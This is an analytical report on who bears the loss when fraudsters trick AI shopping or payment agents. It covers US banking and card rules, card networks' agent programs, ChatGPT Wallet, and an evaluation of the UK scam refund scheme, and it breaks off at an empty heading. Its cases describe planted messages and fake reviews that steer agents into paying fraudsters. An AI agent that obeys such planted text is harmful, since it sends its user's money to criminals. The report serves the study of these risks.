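Some large American banks have tried to settle who bears the loss in their terms of service. Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents that took effect on November 24, 2026, according to Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026). Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes the section as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Citibank's new terms also make customers responsible when someone hacks their agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

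These clauses can't override Regulation E. The Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and the commentary forbids agreements that raise her liability for an unauthorized transfer. The Wells Fargo clause therefore can't make a payment authorized if the law treats it as unauthorized, and it adds little if the law already treats the agent's payment as the customer's own.

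Citibank's position on hacking looks especially hard to defend for consumer accounts. If a hacker steals a login from the agent provider and uses it himself, the facts closely match the CFPB's example of a hacked merchant or lender. Even so, a customer who reads in the terms that she is responsible may not file a dispute.

Regulators have reportedly begun to examine whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Banks can also limit their exposure by keeping outside agents out of customer accounts. *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that major banks were detecting these agents and removing them.

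### Is the law already settled?

Goodwin considers the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favor. In its view, customers are liable for whatever a person or AI agent does with credentials they handed over, unless they had already told the bank they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The firm thinks the serious legal risk is in disputes between the user and the agent provider.

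Goodwin's account is fair for an agent that simply exceeds its instructions, at least when a company holds the credential, but it is less convincing for a manipulated payment. Goodwin doesn't discuss the fraud comment, the CFPB's hacking examples or the possibility that an outsider initiated the transfer. It describes transfers by an agent with furnished credentials as "presumed" authorized, but the regulation contains an exclusion, not a presumption, and the statute puts the burden of proof on the bank. The point about security procedures comes from the law on wires and business payments, not from Regulation E.

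The bankers' white paper is more cautious, even though banks would gain from Goodwin's view. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but leaves open whether they are liable when someone compromises the agent. It also says immediate changes to the law are unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests that the industry could write private rules for agent payments.

Lande, a lawyer who writes for banks, expects AI agents to increase bank liability, perhaps dramatically. He raises the possibility that a consumer was fraudulently induced to give her details to an agent, on the understanding that it would not make unwanted purchases, such as 260 chicken nuggets. That would be hard to argue if an honest provider's product had merely failed, but easier if the provider had knowingly lied about what its agent could do.

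Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other financial services attorneys expect these questions to reach the courts and think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. As of November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. "Largely settled" is therefore too strong for Case A. The bank has the stronger argument if a company held the credential and the agent was tricked by an ordinary lie, but the householder's case improves the more the attack resembles a break-in.

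Case B is easier to predict if the user pays the fraudulent shop by debit card. He let the agent choose the shop, and the agent paid the agreed $400, so the transfer was probably authorized. Regulation E's list of errors does not include goods that never arrive. The card networks' own rules may give him other grounds for a dispute.

### Wires and business payments

Businesses have much less protection than consumers. According to Goodwin, business payment orders and all wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A consumer whose AI agent sends a wire could therefore lose the protection she would have had on an ACH transfer.

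Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a security procedure, such as a code and a phone call to confirm each new payee. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. Courts judge whether a procedure is reasonable partly by the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments and by the procedures similar banks and customers use. To act in good faith, the bank must be honest and meet reasonable standards of fair dealing.

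A firm can sometimes avoid liability for a payment order that the security procedure approved. It has to prove that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with its payments, and that nobody got in through its systems or used information from a source it controlled. A firm that gave an agent access to its payment system would struggle to prove this, because the fraudster's message tricked the agent into using that access.

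Naming the right payee may not protect the sender either. Article 4A generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number in an order, even if the name belongs to someone else, unless the bank knows that the name and number don't match. An order with the contractor's name and the fraudster's account number could therefore go through without any breach of the rules.

### Case A in dollars

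The table shows who bears the $2,000 loss if nobody recovers the money from the fraudster. The consumer rows apply to ACH transfers and other payments that Regulation E covers.

| Customer | Legal view of the payment | Customer bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | The agent provider exceeded its authority | $2,000 | $0 |
| Householder | The fraudster initiated the transfer through the agent | Up to $50 | At least $1,950 |
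| Householder | The householder made the transfer herself | $2,000 | $0 |
| Firm | The firm authorized the order, directly or through its agent | $2,000 | $0 |
| Firm | Unauthorized, but the bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith | $2,000 | $0 |
| Firm | Unauthorized, and the bank skipped the agreed procedure | $0 | $2,000 |

For a firm, the agent's legal status therefore matters less than what the bank did before it sent the money. Suppose the agreed procedure required the bank to call the firm's bookkeeper about any new payee. If the bank called and the bookkeeper approved the account number without checking it, the firm would almost certainly bear the loss. If the bank never called, the firm would have a good claim, although the bank could still argue that the agent had authority to place the order.

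The contractor's invoice remains unpaid in every row. If the householder pays it and gets no refund, she will have spent $4,000 on $2,000 worth of work. Even if the bank refunds her, she may need to pay the contractor before the bank finishes its investigation.

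## When does a card chargeback return the money?

Card payments are easier to recover than bank transfers, mainly because a credit cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. The user in Case B should therefore get back the $400 spent on the fraudulent purchase if his agent paid by credit card. He may get nothing back if someone instead tricked the agent into ordering from an honest shop that delivered the goods.

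### How a chargeback works

The cardholder first tells the card issuer, usually his bank, what is wrong with the charge. The issuer often credits his account while it investigates. If it thinks he has a case, it sends the dispute through the card network to the merchant's bank, with a code from the network's list of accepted reasons. The merchant's bank normally then takes the money from the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence against the claim. If the two banks still disagree, the network can arbitrate, and the losing bank usually pays a fee on top of the disputed sum.

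The reason a cardholder gives for a chargeback determines which evidence can defeat it. If the cardholder alleges fraud, the merchant tries to show that the cardholder authorized the purchase. If the complaint is that the goods never arrived, the merchant needs proof of delivery, and if it is that they were not as described, the merchant needs to show that they matched the listing. A complaint that someone tricked an AI agent doesn't fit neatly under any of these reasons.

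The merchant usually bears the final loss on a successful claim. Suresh, who leads work on agent shopping at the payment processor Worldpay, describes an exception for fraud claims in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. If the agent identifies itself properly and pays with a correctly issued token (a stand-in for the card number), the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk. That exception would not protect a merchant that failed to deliver.

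A fraudulent shop may have moved its money before the dispute arrives. The shop's bank then has to cover the refund, which gives banks a reason to check the shops they take on.

### Authority and the $50 limit

Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, gives credit cardholders rights that do not depend on the card networks. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use of the card. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. If a stranger orders online with only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing.

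Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each. Implied authority covers the smaller choices needed to carry out that task. Apparent authority arises when the cardholder's own conduct gives the seller good reason to believe the agent has permission, even if it does not. Whether any of these exists depends on state law. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems.

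The test for card payments is harder on the user than Regulation E's test for bank transfers because apparent authority counts. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what its user allowed. Under the official commentary, which supports this view, a cardholder who lends someone a card is liable if that person overspends, as under Regulation E.

Apparent authority should help an honest seller more than a dishonest one. A shop that wrote its page to manipulate agents can hardly claim it reasonably believed the order reflected the user's wishes. But the user in Case B did let his agent choose the shop, which looks like actual authority.

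The commentary on fraud might still help the user. Regulation E's commentary covers a fraudster who obtained the consumer's access device, while Regulation Z's also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits a fraudster who steers an agent without holding the card. The user would have to argue that the shop initiated the purchase, although his agent placed the order. The issuer could reply that almost any dishonest sale would then count as unauthorized use, leaving little purpose for the separate rule on undelivered goods.

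An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable has to investigate first. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier ones and checking where the goods went. These checks can expose a thief who ships goods to his own address, but they would reveal little about a purchase an agent was tricked into making, because the goods go to the user's home and the purchase may resemble the user's other shopping.

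### Goods that never arrive

The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives the user in Case B a right to dispute a charge for goods that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if his agent had authority to buy them. The commentary's examples include the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. The user doesn't have to contact the shop first or show that anyone tricked his agent.

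The cardholder's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the error. The issuer then has two full billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. In the meantime, the cardholder can withhold the $400, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. Regulation Z doesn't require the issuer to give a provisional credit, but the cardholder has little need for one if he hasn't paid the bill.

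If the shop responds with a tracking record showing that the parcel went to another town, the claim should still be valid, because delivery to the wrong place is also a billing error. If the shop sends no evidence, it has no real defense, and the issuer can recover the $400 from the shop's bank.

The deadline can also leave the issuer with the loss. Once the time for resolving the dispute has passed, the issuer can't take back a credit on the basis of new evidence that the goods arrived. If the network later rules for the merchant, the cardholder may keep the refund while the issuer pays.

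Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* describes a second obligation of credit card issuers, separate from the billing-error rule. It lets a cardholder raise his contract claims against the merchant with the issuer instead. These claims can cover defects in goods he has accepted, which the billing-error rule excludes, but the conditions are stricter. He must first try to settle with the merchant, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must generally have taken place in his home state or within 100 miles of his address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place. He can also claim only as much as he still owes on the purchase, so someone who has already paid the bill may have nothing to withhold.

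How the agent pays can also affect the billing-error right. The right covers purchases through a payment service only if the card is charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. If an agent loads $500 from a credit card onto a wallet and spends $400 of it a week later, the user probably loses this protection. Digital goods are another difficulty because acceptance by the consumer's "designee" also counts, so an issuer could argue that an agent accepted a worthless data file by downloading it.

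### Credit cards and debit cards

NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), a compliance guide for credit unions, notes that Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right. A debit card user can still ask for a chargeback, because the networks' dispute rules also cover debit purchases. But he then relies on rules between banks instead of a federal right, and the $400 has already left his account.

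Credit cardholders also have more protection against unauthorized charges than debit card users, because their $50 liability limit does not rise if they report a theft late. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* objects to this difference on behalf of card issuers. The networks' "zero liability" promises can remove the cardholder's share of the loss, subject to conditions, and matter most to debit card users who report a theft late. These promises cover only unauthorized transactions, so they would add no protection in Case B if the law treats the agent's purchase as authorized.

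The $50 limit also applies to company cards, although an issuer can agree on different terms with an organization that has at least ten employee cards. Only consumers have the rights over undelivered goods and contract claims.

### When an honest shop delivers

In a variant of Case B, an outsider plants a review on a genuine shop's website. The review steers the agent towards a different $400 appliance, which the outsider manufactures. The shop knows nothing about this and ships what the agent ordered.

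The user now has a much weaker case, because the goods arrived and match their listing, and the shop can say it relied on a valid order from an agent that appeared to have permission. A claim of unauthorized use also fails if the user benefits from the purchase, as he does if he keeps the appliance. Returning it would remove the benefit, but the shop could still argue that the agent had apparent authority.

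His best chance may be to refuse the parcel and claim that he never accepted the goods. Regulation Z covers goods "not accepted", but the commentary's example is a consumer who refuses goods because they do not comply with the contract, and these goods comply with the order. State law decides whether he accepted them, and he almost certainly did if he has used the appliance for a month.

| | Fraudulent shop sends nothing | Honest shop sends what the agent ordered |
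|---|---|---|
| Claim that goods never arrived | Strong | None |
| Claim that goods were not as described | Unnecessary | Weak, because they match the listing |
| Claim of unauthorized use | Uncertain, because the user let the agent choose the shop | Weak, because the shop can rely on apparent authority |
| Likely result on a credit card | The user gets $400 back | The user depends on the shop's return policy |
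| Who probably bears the loss | The shop, or its bank if the shop has vanished | The user, less whatever the appliance is worth to him |

Most chargeback rules depend on whether the seller did what it agreed to do, so a trick by someone else may not affect the outcome. An agent can also make a useless purchase without being tricked. Goodwin imagines one that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves only an hour between connections to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that he authorized only a usable ticket, but the airline would answer that it supplied the ticket the agent ordered.

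### The networks' rules for agents

The card networks have begun to regulate agent purchases, mostly by requiring better identification and records. According to Goodwin, Visa requires agent providers to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. A provider that follows these rules is probably protected from network fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding its authority.

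Suresh reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay framework lets merchants accept agent purchases under their existing card agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine says Mastercard's tokens link a particular agent to a consumer's account and to a record of what the consumer authorized. A bank could therefore identify the agent behind a disputed charge, but would still have to decide who pays.

Suresh finds that card networks have not yet shifted liability for agent purchases, and that the hardest disputes involve no outright fraud. If a shopper says the agent misunderstood him, for example, the loss might fall on the issuer, the merchant, the merchant's bank or the agent provider.

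In April 2026, American Express announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, admitted there had probably been as many press releases about agent shopping as transactions.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* outlines protection against agent errors on US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated. A purchase counts as an error if it deviates from that intent. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, where possible, and can then claim the full price plus reasonable charges that the error caused. American Express may refuse a claim if the instruction used subjective words such as "best" or "really nice". In May 2026 the company still described this protection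 as a future benefit and had not published the full terms.

The outline terms do not depend on why the agent deviated, so a manipulated purchase could qualify. In the consumer bankers' example of an agent that buys five pounds of apples instead of five apples, the cardholder would have a good claim. The cardholder in Case B would not, because the agent bought the right appliance at the agreed price. He could still use the ordinary dispute process. In the honest-shop variant, he would have a claim if he named a model and the agent bought another, but only after trying to return it. If he asked for the best appliance under $400, American Express could refuse.

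### ChatGPT Wallet

On November 13, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a service that lets the company's agents pay by card, starting with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase. They approve it with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

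A ChatGPT Wallet purchase is still charged to the user's ordinary card, which keeps its protections for eligible disputes (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). One example is a dispute over a defective item (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*). Merchants keep control of returns and customer service. None of these launch reports mentions a refund guarantee from OpenAI, so a user whose agent chooses badly seems to have only the merchant's return policy and the card's protections.

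The approval step would probably not prevent Case B. The user would see the right appliance at the right price and approve it, unless he noticed something wrong with the shop. The token would at least stop the shop from learning his real card number. His approval would make it harder to claim that the purchase was unauthorized, but he could still claim that the appliance never arrived.

The approval screen is much more useful when the shop is honest, because the user can notice the wrong product model before he approves the purchase. If he approves it anyway, he has little basis for a dispute. American Express's new protection for agent purchases probably wouldn't help either, since the purchase would match what he had approved. American Express calls the wallet the first integration of its system for agent purchases, but the launch reports mention only existing card protections.

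OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely to agents, within limits on spending, category or time. An approval record would then describe a range of acceptable purchases, and users and merchants could more easily disagree about whether a purchase fell within it. This may take a while, as Visa told Fortune (2026) in June that it expected most agent purchases to require the customer's approval at first.

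### The merchants' objection

Merchants object that they may have to pay for a misunderstanding between a customer and an agent they did not supply. Suresh writes that without a record of the customer's instruction, the outcome of such a dispute is hard to predict, though issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Suresh expects some customers to claim falsely that their agent "went rogue", but gives no figure for how often this happens. Worldpay sells tools for detecting agents, so it has an interest in merchants taking the risk seriously.

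A customer who dislikes what the agent chose may also falsely report a delivery problem. Goodwin warns that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor. Suresh thinks merchants can often win these disputes, but fighting each one costs money. Goodwin adds that large merchants may be able to shift the risk to agent providers by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

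The objection is strongest when the deception happened somewhere the merchant could not see, such as the user's inbox. It is weaker if the planted text was in a review on the merchant's own site, where Wang and colleagues put some of their attacks on shopping agents. The merchant could have screened that review, although a filter might have missed it.

False claims that goods never arrived are an old problem, and a merchant can answer them with delivery records. A false claim about what the customer told his agent is much harder to answer, because the merchant never saw that conversation.

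The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. A quarter of them listed liability and chargebacks for unauthorized agent purchases among their top three concerns, while 32% listed authentication and 32% listed data privacy. Only 41% were very confident in the liability rules. But 27% were sure that agents had already bought from them, so many of these answers probably reflect expectations more than experience.

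Some merchants refuse to sell to agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site, but does not link either decision to chargebacks. Even merchants that want these sales may lose some, because fraud filters built to stop bots can decline a purchase that the user has just approved by fingerprint.

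## Does making banks refund tricked payers work?

Bank transfers have no chargeback, so someone tricked by a scammer into sending one gets the money back only if a bank can recover it or somebody else covers the loss. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to cover most such losses, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims now get more of their money back, and losses have probably fallen, but it is uncertain by how much and whether the benefits exceed the costs.

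### Why the payer used to bear the loss

A bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's payment instructions. The UK Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), after a fraudster persuaded a couple to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that a bank must promptly follow a customer's own clear instruction and need not ask whether the payment is wise. It left open only the claim that the bank had been too slow in trying to get the money back. The refund rules for unauthorized payments did not apply, because the customer had agreed to the payment, even though she was deceived.

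The consumer group Which? had challenged this position in 2016 with a super-complaint, a formal complaint that the regulator must answer. According to Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, this led to a voluntary refund code in 2019, which most major banks signed, and then to the compulsory scheme.

The voluntary code left many scam losses unrefunded. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned, firms that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023. Other firms repaid 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. Firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, whether or not they had signed.

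### How the British refund works

The requirement covers the UK networks Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones. Individuals, very small businesses and small charities can claim. The requirement doesn't cover international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same firm, or payments to another account the victim controls.

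It also excludes civil disputes, meaning disagreements with a genuine seller about quality or delivery. A bank may struggle to tell such a dispute from a scam in which the seller never intended to send the goods. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, firms reject another £16 of claims as civil disputes.

The victim must report the scam to her own bank within 13 months of the last payment. The bank must notify the receiving firm within two hours and then decide whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days to refund her. It can pause that deadline if it needs more information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day. The receiving firm pays half of the refund.

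The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can also refuse a claim if it shows that the customer failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Under the standard, she must consider clear warnings that the payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about it, and report it to the police or let the firm do so. Neither the excess nor the standard applies if a customer's vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

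### A refund on £2,000

Suppose the householder in Case A had no agent. She reads the fraudster's message herself, believes that her contractor has changed banks, and sends £2,000 by Faster Payments. (Whether the scheme also protects her when the message deceives her agent is a separate legal question.)

If her bank accepts the claim and deducts the full excess, she receives £2,000 − £100 = £1,900. The two firms pay £950 each.

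| Claim | Householder bears | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with a £100 excess | £100 | £950 | £950 |
| Accepted, and she is vulnerable | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Refused for gross negligence | £2,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Outside the scheme, because the fraudster's account is abroad | £2,000 | £0 | £0 |

The last row would be the same if the fraudster used an account at her own bank, although the bank could still choose to refund her.

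The British scheme mostly reimburses payers rather than reversing their payments. The payer gets her refund even if nobody catches the fraudster. Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value of refundable claims. At that rate, they would recover £320 of the £2,000. If the firms kept that money to offset the refund in the first row, they would still lose £1,580 between them.

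### Did losses fall?

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 payment firms for April 2023 to September 2025. Its estimate of losses uses 19 of them, which handle 95% of Faster Payments. It counted each scam in the month the victim paid, and included only scams that victims reported within six months. Without that limit, recent months would seem to have fewer scams because some victims had not yet discovered the fraud.

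The evaluation compares April to December 2023 with the first year of the requirement. It treats the nine months in between as a transition, because firms knew the final rules by December 2023 and may have started preparing. The statistical model is simple:

monthly losses = 2023 baseline + transition effect + post-policy effect + summer effects + error

The model includes summer terms because losses peaked every summer. The estimated effect after the policy is a fall in losses of £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year, which is 21% of the baseline. Moving the start of the transition three months earlier or later gives a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month. Losses fell more steeply as a share of the money people sent, from £181 per £1 million to £116.

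The number of scams is harder to interpret. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Frontier Economics estimates that this meant 34,800 fewer scams a year, assuming an average of 1.7 payments per scam throughout. But monthly scam payments rose again in 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above the 2023 peak. Small purchase scams drove much of the increase. Some firms also reported that fraudsters were splitting large payments into several small ones to avoid detection.

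The requirement applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare. The best evidence that it caused some of the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. This fits the incentives, since receiving firms had previously paid nothing. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, but one bad year is unlikely to explain why the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money per pound as the best. One firm also told the evaluators that its new liability was "the main driver behind the investment" in better controls.

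Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, seem to show the opposite trend, but many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments made before the refund requirement began. Domestic consumer claims over Faster Payments rose 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, which can be long after the payment. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light.

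UK Finance objects that the evaluation under-reports romance and investment scams, which it says are increasing significantly. The evaluators accept that they cannot yet measure scams that take a long time to come to light. The total reduction would be £91 million a year if, as an assumption, these scams fell as much as the others.

Delays in reporting investment scams do not fully explain the difference. Even excluding those scams, UK Finance's claims were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Late reports of romance scams and the surge in small purchase scams may explain some of this increase. The 21% fall is therefore an estimate for scams that victims notice fairly quickly. It is an average over a year, and the trend was worsening by the end of that year.

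Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Consumer losses to international transfer scams, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the regulator settled the rules. Most people interviewed for the evaluation thought fraudsters were shifting to other kinds of payment.

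### What it cost firms and customers

Total refunds barely changed. Firms repaid a larger share of losses, which added about £39 million a year, but a fall in fraud saved them about the same amount. The effect varied widely between firms. One firm's annual refund bill fell by £14 million and another's rose by £18 million. For one firm, the increase was 2.6% of revenue.

Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in losses gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

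That result depends heavily on which scams are counted. The range becomes −£4 million to £8 million after adding the assumed £18 million fall in scams that are slow to surface and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in international scams. The cost figures are also rough. When a firm could not say how much of its spending was due to the policies, the evaluators assumed 50% for the low estimate and 80% for the high one.

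The evaluators still think the true net benefit is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the requirement. That is plausible, given that criminals have better AI tools than they did in 2023, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also leaves out the distress that prevented scams would have caused. In a survey for the regulator, only 15% of victims said the scam had not affected them in the long term.

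Mandatory refunds have also inconvenienced customers. Firms described giving more warnings, asking more questions and freezing more payments, especially for crypto and international transfers. One said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Delays can hurt businesses more than individuals, because a late transfer may hold up wages or a property purchase.

Firms did not supply comparable figures on how many genuine payments they delay, so the total effect of this friction is unknown. It has not driven people away from Faster Payments, where the number of transactions grew by 12% in the first year. A provider of payments made directly from bank accounts reported that when one firm began requiring a card reader for a customer's first payment to a merchant, the share of customers who completed the payment dropped by about ten percentage points.

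### Do refunds make people careless?

Some banks warned that customers would take less care if someone else bore the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Frontier Economics found no evidence that this had happened, but its tests could easily have missed a modest change.

Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough. No one tracked such rejections before October 2024, so this figure can't be compared with earlier ones. Some banks say gross negligence is so hard to prove that they hardly ever rely on it, so a low rejection rate could mean either that customers are careful or that the rule is hard to use. Repeat claims are slightly better evidence. Their share was rising, but the rise began before the refund requirement and did not speed up afterwards.

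In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew that the refund policy existed, and about half of recent victims had tried to get their money back. People are unlikely to become careless because of a rule they have never heard of, which counts against a large effect so far. Low awareness also makes the first year a weak test of what will happen once most people know about refunds. In the same survey, 53% of people who had previously received a refund were confident of getting their money back if they were tricked, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims. The policy can make people less careful only if they expect a refund, though expecting one doesn't necessarily mean they take less care.

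Banks expect refunds to make customers less careful mainly with small purchases. One bank gave the example of a customer who might buy expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without any checks, because the bank would refund the money if they never arrived. Purchase-scam payments rose by more than 10% after the refund requirement began, but Faster Payments as a whole grew at a similar rate, so the increase could have happened without customers becoming less careful.

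Refunds could also tempt people to claim falsely that they were scammed. Among 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter. The entire increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed the old voluntary code. Firms rejected only 0.2% of claims as false, but one told the evaluators that a customer's first false claim would probably succeed, because the deadlines leave little time to investigate.

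### Why the refund rate is 65%, 88% or 97%

Official sources give three quite different refund rates for the same scheme, mainly because they divide by different totals.

The lowest figure, 65%, is the share of all confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments that firms refunded between January and September 2025, up from 54% before the requirement. For many firms, the total includes payments the scheme doesn't cover, such as those to crypto exchanges. It also includes claims firms refused because the customer was not cautious enough. The 65% figure is the best of the three for judging how victims fare overall, and the only one that can be compared with earlier years.

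The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026), which reports £316 million refunded in the 18 months to March 2026. The dashboard describes this as 88% of "the money lost to APP scams", but according to its notes, the total covers only claims that a firm has accepted as refundable at least in part. Within those claims, the total still includes the excess, losses above the cap and individual payments that did not qualify, so the figure would not reach 100% even if every firm fully complied.

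The Payment Systems Regulator gives the highest figure in its announcement of the evaluation, where it says that firms are refunding 97% for "claims in-scope of the policy". The announcement doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure may leave out money that firms don't have to repay. The dashboard figures imply an average refundable claim of about £1,190. If firms deducted £100 from 60% of claims, that would remove about 5% of the total, and unpaid losses above the cap make up roughly another 3%. Adding both to 88% gives 96%, which is close to the regulator's 97%.

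The Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* adds to the confusion with an unrelated 97%, the share of claims that firms resolved within 35 days, including those they rejected.

A victim's chances of a refund also depend on her bank. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of all confirmed losses. Differences in record-keeping and in the kinds of scam that customers fall for explain some of this range, but firms also apply the rules differently. One rejected 28% of claims by value for lack of caution, while most larger firms rejected less than 1%. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable.

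### What banks and consumer groups want

Banks object that they are paying for scams that start elsewhere. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of cases and 30% of losses, while those that start with calls and texts make up 12% of cases and 31% of losses. Technology and telecoms companies contribute nothing to refunds under the scheme. The regulator's managing director, David Geale, has called for a "step-change" in how these companies deal with fraud.

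Which? agrees that platforms should do more. Ramsey notes that enforcement of the UK's rules on fraudulent advertising has been delayed until at least 2027. But the group sees no reason to make victims wait for it, and argues that the evaluation proves financial incentives work on banks. Its main complaint now is that people with similar claims can get different results from different banks.

The two sides also disagreed about the cap. The regulator first proposed £415,000, then cut it to £85,000 shortly before the scheme began, after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The regulator expected the lower cap to reduce compulsory refunds by about £30 million a year. In the first year, victims got back only £4.9 million less than they would have under the higher cap, partly because some banks chose to refund losses above £85,000. Only 108 refundable claims exceeded that amount.

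That figure will probably rise as investment scams come to light, because they tend to involve larger sums. The new cap also matched the UK's deposit insurance limit, which has since increased to £120,000. The cap makes no difference for a £2,000 invoice.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to consult formally on changes to the scheme in December 2026 and announce a decision in May 2027. Planned topics include claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days, and possible guidance on customer caution, civil disputes and payments between a victim's own accounts. The regulator also plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use most.

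### The American dispute over Zelle

US law gives tricked payers no general right to a refund like the British one, because Regulation E usually treats transfers they send themselves as authorized. The resulting dispute has centered on Zelle, a network for near-instant transfers between US bank accounts. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services.

In December 2024, the CFPB sued Early Warning Services, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. It alleged that customers of the three banks had lost more than $870 million since Zelle's launch in 2017, and that the companies lacked proper safeguards and mishandled complaints. Part of the case concerned payments that Regulation E already covers, so a win would not have given every scam victim a right to a refund.

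The CFPB dropped the suit in March 2025, after the change of administration, and cannot bring the same claims again. No court ruled on the allegations. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services that August under state law. Her complaint alleged that weak security had let scammers take more than $1 billion from Zelle users between 2017 and 2023.

The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in Congress in 2024, came closer to the British approach. It would have extended federal protection to people whom scammers trick into sending money, and made the sending and receiving banks share the cost. It did not pass before that Congress ended. Zelle's banks had begun refunding victims of some impostor scams in 2023, but they did so under the network's own rules, which the banks can change.

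If an American customer sent $2,000 over Zelle to someone posing as her contractor, her refund would therefore depend on whether her case fitted those rules. A British customer who lost £2,000 in the same way could normally expect to get at least £1,900 back.

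## Would UK or EU law refund a payment made by a tricked agent?

British law offers two main routes to a refund. A bank must refund a payment that its customer never authorized, and since October 2024 it must usually refund one that a scammer tricked the customer into authorizing. The householder in Case A fits neither rule well. She never agreed to pay the fraudster, but her software made the payment, and he deceived the software rather than her. Her better argument is that the payment was unauthorized, but it rests on rules from 2017 and her bank has a serious answer to it.

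### What the 2017 Regulations require

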